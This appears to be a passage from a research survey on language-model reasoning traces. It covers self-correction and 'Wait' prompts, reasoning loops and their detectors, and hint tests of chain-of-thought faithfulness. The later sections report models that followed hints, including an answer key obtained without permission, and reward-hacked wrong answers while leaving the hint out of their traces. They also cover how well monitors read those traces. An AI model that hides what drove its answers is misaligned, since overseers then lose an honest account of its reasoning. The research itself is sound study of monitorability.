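Across 14 models that hadn't been trained to write long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It appeared even with errors as simple as "1 + 1 = 3". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. With that word, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 achieved without help.

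Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved 91.6% of school mathematics problems after Tsui placed an error in its response, and 88.9% when the error was the user's. This is the strongest evidence that training on reasoning traces gives models a real ability to correct themselves. It is consistent with the low rates that Kang and colleagues found, because Tsui made sure there was always an error to correct, and usually an easy one.

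Every test text contained a mistake, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The errors were also not the tested model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to fix at least that many, but the low rate suggests that many real errors go uncorrected because the model can't recognize them, whoever they are attributed to.

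Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the median number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" per example was zero. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 short reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of these traces were about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it probably learned a general habit of reacting to errors.

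Other attempts to teach correction have gone less well. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used artificial errors chosen to cover the mistakes a model might plausibly make, but this didn't teach models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all of them. The trained models still repaired their own wrong answers at about the same rate, around 4–6% for each new candidate. However, all of the training traces already contained plenty of reflection. Examples can probably teach a model to reconsider its answer, as Tsui's did, without giving it the skills it needs to find the right one.

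*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined how well four models that weren't trained as reasoning models detect and recover from errors, using 15,200 traces and 27,568 alternative continuations. It concludes that the main obstacle is detecting errors during writing, since inserting an expression of uncertainty did steer the models away from mistaken paths. But even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so detection is only part of the difficulty.

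### Finding a better idea and dropping it

More recent models often notice that something is wrong and still don't fix it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in eleven models using 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and the placement of letters. It found 0.53 changes of mind, or "aha" moments, per rebus, compared with 0.03 per problem on the 500 MATH problems that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used.

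They describe the state of a model's reasoning at each point by its current candidate answer, the clues it has used, and how well the clues fit the candidate. They score each part from 0 to 1 and take the average as the quality of the state. Suppose a puzzle shows the word STAND above the letter I, for "I understand". A model that proposes "stand by me" might score 0 for the answer, 0.5 for the clues and 0.5 for the fit, an average of 0.33. If it notices that I is *under* STAND and proposes "I understand", it scores 1. If it then goes back to "stand by me", it has failed to keep the better state it found.

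Models lost between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they found. The highest rate was for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro, which lost 653 of 1,084. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces in which it noticed a conflict between its candidate and the clues showed no improvement afterwards.

| Model | Better states kept | Noticed conflicts followed by an improvement | First answer right | Final answer right |
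| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 75.5% | 67.3% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.8% | 46.2% | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.1% | 47.3% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.0% | 33.1% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 39.8% | 59.0% | 85.6% | 86.4% |

The last two columns cover only traces with an identifiable first and final answer, so they can't be used to rank the models. Each row still shows a gain, and all eleven models gained, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones.

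The high failure rates make that gain easy to overlook. They also come from scoring against the correct solution, which the models didn't have. When a model's trace includes the right answer among several others, dropping it may have been reasonable given the information available to the model.

Language models labelled the traces. On 50 of them, two model judges agreed about 90% of the time on whether a real change had occurred. The researchers also compared the scoring method with human labels on 110 traces. It scored 80.3% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 65.3% for searching for reflective phrases. The traces from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were probably summaries rather than complete traces, since they averaged only 154 and 105 characters per puzzle, about a sentence or two.

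To see why models stick with wrong answers, the researchers stopped two Qwen models when they had just identified a conflict but still favored a wrong answer. They then either let the model continue or deleted its earlier reasoning, leaving only the puzzle and a short note of the clues and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong candidate | Reached the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
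| Qwen 3.7 Plus | left in | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | deleted | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | left in | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | deleted | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The old text evidently kept the models on their first idea. This is some evidence that the trace influences what comes next and isn't just a commentary. But most models that dropped a wrong answer after their reasoning was deleted gave another wrong one. Deleting the reasoning also led to more errors where the model had been right.

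Running Qwen 3.7 Plus three times from the same point and letting it choose among the results helped a little. When the earlier reasoning was deleted, at least one run reached the right answer in 16 of 60 cases, twice as many as when the reasoning was kept. The model chose the right answer in only 10 of those 16.

### Asking for a second look

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran each problem again with an added prompt to reconsider: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the small model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers but turned 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point, and accuracy on Rush Hour hardly changed.

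The paper doesn't report a second run without the added sentence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of asking the model to reconsider from that of giving it another turn. Luck can't explain the gain in mathematics, because a fresh attempt under the same conditions should do about as well as the first on average. The gain also didn't hold for every model. On smaller sets of mathematics traces, the same sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.2.

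The benefit was greatest when the first attempt had high entropy. For the most uncertain fifth of the small model's mathematics attempts, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1%, while for the rest it rose from 35.9% to 41.8%. A developer could use entropy to decide when a second look is worthwhile. But high entropy may only pick out problems with more room for improvement. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem across all these runs, entropy barely predicted whether the second answer would be right. The relationship was strong in a smaller test with three other wordings.

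By contrast, in mathematics, traces with unprompted shifts remained 7.4 points less accurate than other traces, even at high entropy. Prompting for a second look makes the model reconsider every answer, including those it was confident in. An unprompted shift usually happens only after something has gone wrong, so comparing the two doesn't show that prompting produces better reasoning.

### Recovery with outside information

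Asking a model to look again gives it no new facts. Guo, Qin and colleagues supplied some by describing what was visible in 100 of their puzzles. Accuracy rose from 39% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 47% to 61% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 63% to 73% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Adding a hint about how the puzzle worked raised accuracy by another 5 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 1 point for Qwen 3.8 Max, but lowered Claude's by 2 points. Many of the wrong answers had therefore begun with a failure to see the clues properly, which rereading the trace would not have fixed.

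The models received these facts before they started, but *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a system that supplies information after a specific failure. A model works through a puzzle one numbered step at a time, while a separate program called a validator checks whether the steps are allowed. When a line of attempts fails, the model names an earlier step to return to and gives a reason. The software then deletes everything after that step.

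In one version, called reset, the model continues as if the failed attempt had never happened. In another, called traced, the software adds a short record of the failure. The paper's example contains three facts:

- **Reason:** the step was invalid because it "must fill exactly one empty cell".
- **Explored step:** the failed attempt began at step 2.
- **Error step:** it ended at step 4.

The record shows that the model went from step 2 to step 4, where it filled either no cell or more than one, and the validator rejected the move. The model then returned to a point before step 2, and the software discarded the whole branch. But steps 2 and 3 may have been good. The rule broken at step 4 concerns only the form of a single move, so returning to step 3 and filling one cell might have been enough.

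Other errors would spread further. If the model had put a wrong number in an empty cell at step 2, the move would have been allowed, and the contradiction might not have appeared until step 4. The validator would then have reported an error at step 4, when the right repair was to go back to before step 2. Annotators of such logs have to distinguish the first mistake from the first mistake that a check detected.

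The traced version is a compromise between the two conditions in which Guo, Qin and colleagues tested the Qwen models. It removes the long text that might keep the model on its earlier approach but leaves a note of what failed, which should make the model less likely to try the same thing again. Training a model to go back doesn't by itself teach it to use such a note, so the designers added artificial notes to the training examples, each followed by a valid way to continue.

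These logs also have to be read differently from an ordinary trace, because the software wrote the note. Evidence that the model understood the failure has to come from what it does next, even if the note describes the failure accurately. If the model fills exactly one cell on its new attempt, it may have used the information. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) makes a similar comparison by testing whether an attempt made after reflection fails in the same category as the first. A model that keeps failing in the same way after each return may be caught in a loop.

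## Loops: measurements and synthetic experiments on stuck reasoning

A model in a loop may repeat one sentence hundreds of times, or it may keep returning to a failed step in different words. Most measurements cover exact repetition, because a program can detect it without analyzing the meaning of the text.

### How often models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. All nine models looped at low temperatures. These are some of the rates under greedy decoding:

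| Model | Responses that looped |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker models learned from traces written by QwQ-32B. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of loops. The effect of problem difficulty also supports this conclusion, as OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

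Two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. A loop therefore doesn't always mean the model was stuck on the problem.

### Two stuck traces

Pipis and colleagues examined two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's traces closely. In one problem, the letters A to L form six random pairs, each pair becomes a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the model must find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeatedly restated that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. It never reached the useful observation that, for the last word to contain G, no pair can have both letters after G.

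The other problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. After setting aside the last digit, it still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It noticed the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake about five more times.

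The researchers then sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher, at temperature 0.7, starting from the points where the student got stuck. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations on the letter problem contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's. On the digit problem, all 50 of the teacher's continuations fixed the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's.

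The student eventually got past that contradiction but then got stuck again while listing sums of three digits. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from there looped too. The teacher may have had the same weakness, or the long, confused text may have caused it to loop.

### When the easy step wins

Pipis and colleagues propose that a model can learn to avoid a useful step because it is hard to identify. Suppose the training traces take an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p, and otherwise take the one useful step that suits the problem. There are n equally common kinds of problem, each with its own useful step, and the student can't tell them apart. It has to use the same probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful ones. Training minimizes the average loss

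L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n, which means the student matches the overall frequency of each step. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each useful step gets 0.14 and the easy one keeps 0.30. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step, even though the training traces made progress 70% of the time. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model picks it again.

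To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer on star-shaped mazes. In each maze, a start point leads to a hub with five paths leading out, one of which ends at the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right path at the hub was hard to learn, while every other move was easy.

Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned to choose correctly at the hub, and the loops almost disappeared. Both versions had the same easy jump back to the start, so the difference in looping came from the difficulty of the useful step.

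Raising the temperature improved accuracy, but the model still hadn't learned the right path. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, accuracy rose from near zero under greedy decoding to about 72% at temperature 1, but the average walk took 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Real models showed a similar pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students rarely looped but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

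Higher temperature also reduces looping outside mathematics. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), Qwen3-8B reviewed 200 stories, and its loop rate fell from 14.5% at temperature 0 to 4.5% at temperature 1.

### Mistakes that keep coming back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another maze experiment, Pipis and colleagues used training walks that chose a path from the hub at random, followed it to the end, and, if the path was wrong, returned to the hub to choose again. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted. In 80% of pairs of consecutive visits to the hub, it ranked the same path first both times.

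Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model kept trying the same one or two paths and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes. Its second-ranked option also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never took it, so the persistence can't come only from the model reading its own earlier choices.

Here a higher temperature worked well, because the errors were small. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Changing the training walks to favour untried paths also worked, and it eliminated the loops even under greedy decoding. (Pipis and colleagues later retrained the maze models to fix an error in their code. The numbers changed, but the main conclusions did not.)

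These experiments show that either kind of learning error is enough to cause loops in a small model. They are weaker evidence about loops in real traces. The digit problem looks like a recurring mistake, but the teacher nearly always avoided it, so the student's error was large. Nobody can list all the steps open to a real model and add up their probabilities, as the researchers could for the mazes.

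### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next more likely. In both of the OpenThinker traces, the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 during the final loop. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the mazes by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. Early in a walk the model behaved almost as before, but after several returns to the start it became nearly certain to return again.

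Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculated when a model can still escape. Let Qⱼ be the probability of writing one more copy of a passage after j copies. The probability that a loop with k copies continues for at least m more is

P = Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1)

The loop has about a 37% chance of lasting another 100 copies if each Q is 0.99, and it never ends if each Q is 1.

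Top-p, a common sampling setting, can raise Q to 1. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. At that threshold, a repeating token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one left. Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no exit during the last ten repetitions, while every passage still had one without top-p. Some software applies top-p before temperature, in which case no temperature setting can restore the exit.

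Repeated text in a trace is therefore a cause of further repetition as well as a symptom of being stuck.

### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops. Some ask for long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others are recursive puzzles. The researchers distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. They ran open models at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and used the default settings for models accessed through commercial interfaces.

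| Type of model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% |
| 3 base models | 14–21% | 0.2–2% |
| 5 models trained to follow instructions | 18–25% | 0–3% |
| 6 models behind commercial interfaces, reasoning turned on | 4–19% | 0.3–5% |

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. This fits the account of Pipis and colleagues, since reasoning traces contain many easy steps that go back over earlier work, such as restating and rechecking.

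Duan and colleagues report no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But their figures suggest that larger models have fewer statement loops. As size increased, the rate fell from 45% to 37% to 36% in the distilled Qwen models, and from 10% to 5% to 4% in the Qwen3 models. Numerical loops showed no such decline.

The overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In one of the puzzles, the model has to give the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, and there are more than a million of them. On the 2025 AIME, at the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of problems.

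Some of the numerical loops may also be correct answers. One problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues counted more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop, so they would count this correct answer as a loop if the model writes each digit as a separate token.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

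To see how statement loops develop, Duan and colleagues sorted the models' internal states for each sentence into 200 groups. The states began cycling through the same groups before the traces repeated any sentence word for word. In this phase, the models wrote things like "Wait, let me think differently" and then repeated the same reasoning in different words.

The researchers used this phase as a warning. A probe gives each sentence i a score xᵢ for how much its internal state resembles a loop, and a running total adds up the evidence:

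Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. A single high score soon fades from the total, but a run of high scores makes it grow. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

In tests on eight models, the alarm caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also went off in 24–34% of normal traces, which would be a serious problem in practice, although Duan and colleagues call this false-alarm rate low. If 50 of 1,000 traces loop, an alarm that catches 75% of them and goes off in 30% of the rest would correctly flag about 38 traces and wrongly flag 285.

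Duan and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a detector that reads only the text. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became more frequent before the loops, so counting them might have given a similar warning. A single "wait" is weak evidence of a loop, however. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* examined thousands of loops from an early version of one of the company's small models. The repetition began with "wait" in fewer than 3% of them and with "the" in 11%.

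### What detectors miss and what they wrongly flag

A looser rule finds more loops but also flags more ordinary text. When Pipis and colleagues required only 10 repetitions of a 10-token sequence, QwQ-32B's loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that used the same long expression many times. Their stricter rule avoids these false alarms, but it would miss a trace in which the model made the same mistake six times in different words and then ran out of tokens.

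Lists can cause both false alarms and missed loops, because a good list repeats its format and a failed one may keep changing its numbers. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest Gemma 4 model to name the 88 constellations. In one response, it got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The 30-token rule would miss this loop because the item numbers keep changing.

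Their own detector ignores item numbers and flags outputs that contain four identical lines in a row or end in an exact repetition. They checked it against human labels on 81 outputs. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were loops, and it found 82% of the loops.

Reasonable detectors can disagree widely. On the same 400 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, this detector found 74 loops and Liquid AI's found 181. Liquid AI's rule requires a passage to repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it isn't clear which count is more accurate.

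Comparing meanings instead of words can catch repetition with small variations. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) flagged any paragraph that a separate model rated as almost identical in meaning to an earlier one. By this measure, more than 55% of the tokens that three distilled DeepSeek models wrote on hard science questions under greedy decoding were repetition. The threshold was so strict that it would still miss looser rewording.

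*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) instead defines a loop as repeatedly returning to a step the model has already rejected. That would cover the digit problem without counting a proper list as a loop, but someone has to judge which steps the model rejected. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a loop only if the text keeps recurring and the response also reaches the length limit. This avoids counting deliberate restatement as a loop, but it can't be used to stop a loop early because the response must first reach the limit.

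### Stopping, resampling and handing over

Stopping a loop mostly saves tokens. Xie, Zhong and colleagues trained a probe to recognize repetitive paragraphs, cut the trace after two such paragraphs in a row, and prompted the model to finish. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under greedy decoding, this shortened responses to hard science questions by 54% and lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 42.4%. In most other tests accuracy changed by about a point or less, so the deleted text had contributed little. Some responses started looping again after the cut.

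Duan and colleagues interrupted loops with the words "Conclude now and provide the answer." The models then had up to 4,000 tokens to finish reasoning, and did so in 58–80% of numerical loops. For statement loops, interrupting at the early warning worked somewhat better than waiting for the repetition. These figures count every run that finished, whether or not its answer was right.

Resampling works better from an early point. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied failed traces in general, not just loops. They cut some of Qwen3-4B's failed AIME traces at ten places and sampled 16 continuations from each place. Continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but beyond some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Later cuts left fewer tokens to finish, which may explain part of the drop.

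Inserting "Wait" at the cut helped little more than plain resampling, although Tsui had found it very effective in models not trained to reason. Sending the same words as a new message from the user worked much better. Jeon and colleagues built a system that chooses where to cut and then sends the message "Resolve this concisely." Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. The system also cut traces that had reached no answer, so some of the gain may come from getting the model to finish in time.

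A stronger model can rescue a trace if it takes over soon enough. QwQ-32B solved the digit problem in all five greedy attempts when it took over at the first contradiction, but in none when it took over after the student had got stuck a second time. Removing the repetitive text before the handover would probably be safer, though Pipis and colleagues didn't test that.

### Penalties and training

Many systems discourage loops by lowering the probability of tokens that the model has already used. This can make the output much worse, because good text repeats words too. Xie, Zhong and colleagues found that one such penalty reduced a model's accuracy on MATH problems from 91% to 44%. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty to a Gemma 4 model that was writing a program, it began inventing commands instead of reusing the real ones.

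A weak penalty may not be enough to get a model out of a loop, so Chen and Wang designed one that grows each time the model continues the same passage in the same way. With this penalty, only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, and accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same.

Training can make loops less likely to start. Liquid AI finds the token that begins the first repetition and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that point. Under greedy decoding, this reduced Qwen3.5-4B's loop rate from 22.9% to 1%, and its test scores rose. Afterward, the model did better at low temperatures than at temperature 1, so part of the usual benefit of a higher temperature may have come from avoiding loops rather than from exploring more ideas. Training for too long made the model worse and often created new loops.

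*LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes how Liquid AI discouraged loops at two stages of training. After learning from example traces, the model looped on 15.0% of test prompts. Training it to prefer other responses over looping ones reduced this to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning with an early penalty on repetition reduced it to 0.4%. By contrast, Pipis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made little difference to loops in Phi-4. Rewarding right answers may not remove loops unless training also targets them directly.

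A response without detectable repetition can still be stuck. Lazaridis and colleagues applied Liquid AI's training method to Qwen3.5-4B. The trained model looped on none of the 181 prompts on which the original model had looped, but on 113 of them it still wrote until it hit the token limit.

They also reduced loops in the four Gemma 4 models, from 46 to 12 in 384 test responses, by altering a small number of components inside each network. When the two larger models were allowed to write more, many of their remaining failures were endless attempts to correct themselves. One model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode, repeatedly rejecting it and starting over. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the facts needed to answer, in which case preventing repetition could not supply them.

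## Controlled experiments: altering the prompt, the trace or the training text

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when a researcher adds the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If this happens reliably, the added line caused the change, whatever reasons appear in the trace. The researcher can then check whether the trace mentions the line.

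Researchers have also altered traces partway through to see whether the answer changes, and have trained models on traces that belong to other problems.

### Hints in the prompt

In a hint test, the model answers each question with and without a hint. Researchers select the cases where the hint switched the answer to the hinted option and count how many of those traces mention the hint. If the hint switches 30 of 100 answers and 12 of those 30 traces mention it, the mention rate is 40%.

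Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these swayed the models without appearing in their traces. An online post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the answer changes with the biasing feature while the reasoning in the traces stays roughly the same, the trace can't be the only path from the question to the answer.

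The best-known figures on how often models mention a hint they have used come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic summarizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

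The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its traces and so to mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, a model asked which of four things raises cancer risk might argue at length for fish, the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint.

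### Why the rates differ so much

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and only wrong hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a Claude model judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Young also scored the traces with a program that looked for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models:

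| What the hint contained | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

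The program accepted any trace with a matching phrase, while the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but supports the same option with independent reasoning would count under the program's rule but might not count under the judge's. Both methods are defensible, so a rate from a hint test is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

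Young also counted keywords separately in the traces and the final answers, and found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgment, but a final answer usually leaves out most of what is in the trace, so the gap isn't good evidence of suppression. It is still a good reason to monitor both.

Hint tests ignore the cases where the answer doesn't change, which are most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many didn't mention the cue in those cases. The paper treats this as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh, since a cue that didn't affect the answer need not appear in an account of how the model reached it. The omission does matter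 when the trace is used to monitor what the model has read.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Models that act as agents get much of their information from tools, for example by searching a user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of a cue matters. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue reveals the user's political views.

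The researchers took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how many of their traces included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models wrote such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the preference.

A model that rarely follows cues has little to leave out, so the researchers also calculated the share of all cases in which the answer matched the preference and the trace stated no such decision:

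unverbalized adoption = (share of answers that match) × (1 − share of those traces that state the decision)

If half the answers match the cue and 40% of the traces for those answers state the decision, unverbalized adoption is 30% of all answers. The measured rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools, again in every model.

Some of that difference may come from coincidence. Each issue had two predefined sides, and answers matched the user's side in only 43–58% of cases, depending on the condition. Some would have matched without any influence from the cue, so their traces would contain no decision to follow it. If models pay less attention to tool results, more of the matches will be coincidences when the cue appears there. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

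Simple instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap in openness between user and tool cues. Telling models to state where each piece of information came from narrowed it in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because openness about user cues fell. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna look for tailored answers in the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71–0.73. Reading the trace as well as the answer improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues from the user, with no detectable improvement for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace in all conditions.

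### Training models to mention hints

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write traces from which another model, the monitor, could predict how they would answer without the cue. A good trace mentions the cue's influence if and only if there was one. They scored the monitor's predictions by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it caught and the share of uninfluenced answers it didn't flag, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score zero.

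This training raised the monitor's score by about 35 points, far more than asking the model to be faithful or having it reason for longer. But the improvement did not carry over to cues against an option instead of for one. The model may have learned to report only a familiar kind of influence. When the researchers asked related questions without inserted cues, the training improved the predictions by only about 2 points.

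More frequent mentions are also not always an improvement. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) altered models' internal activations to make the models acknowledge cues. The paper warns that this could make a model claim to have used a cue it ignored, or rely more on misleading cues, so it also measured how often models used a cue without mentioning it. That rate fell from 31% to 5% on one set of general-knowledge questions but changed much less on two harder sets.

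### What silence about a hint shows

Using a hint takes almost no reasoning because the model only has to copy a letter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 report that this limits what hint tests can show. Du and colleagues cite that report for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model could fail to mention an easy hint and still have to write out a long calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks didn't require a trace and that the results might differ on harder ones.

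In an experiment by Du and colleagues, a cue in the prompt usually settled a small Qwen3 model's answer before the reasoning began. They gave the model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step.

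Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This is at most weak evidence against METR's argument, because copying the hinted letter is just as easy when the question is harder. A better test would use a hint that takes several written steps to exploit.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers another partial defence, arguing that some apparently unfaithful traces are only incomplete. A trace can omit the hint and still accurately describe other considerations that affected the answer. But a reader looking for the hint's influence would still miss it. Many of the influences that monitors look for, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer key, are as easy to use as the hints in these tests. The low rates are therefore a reason to worry that traces will omit such shortcuts, but they provide little evidence about how closely a trace follows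 a long derivation.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

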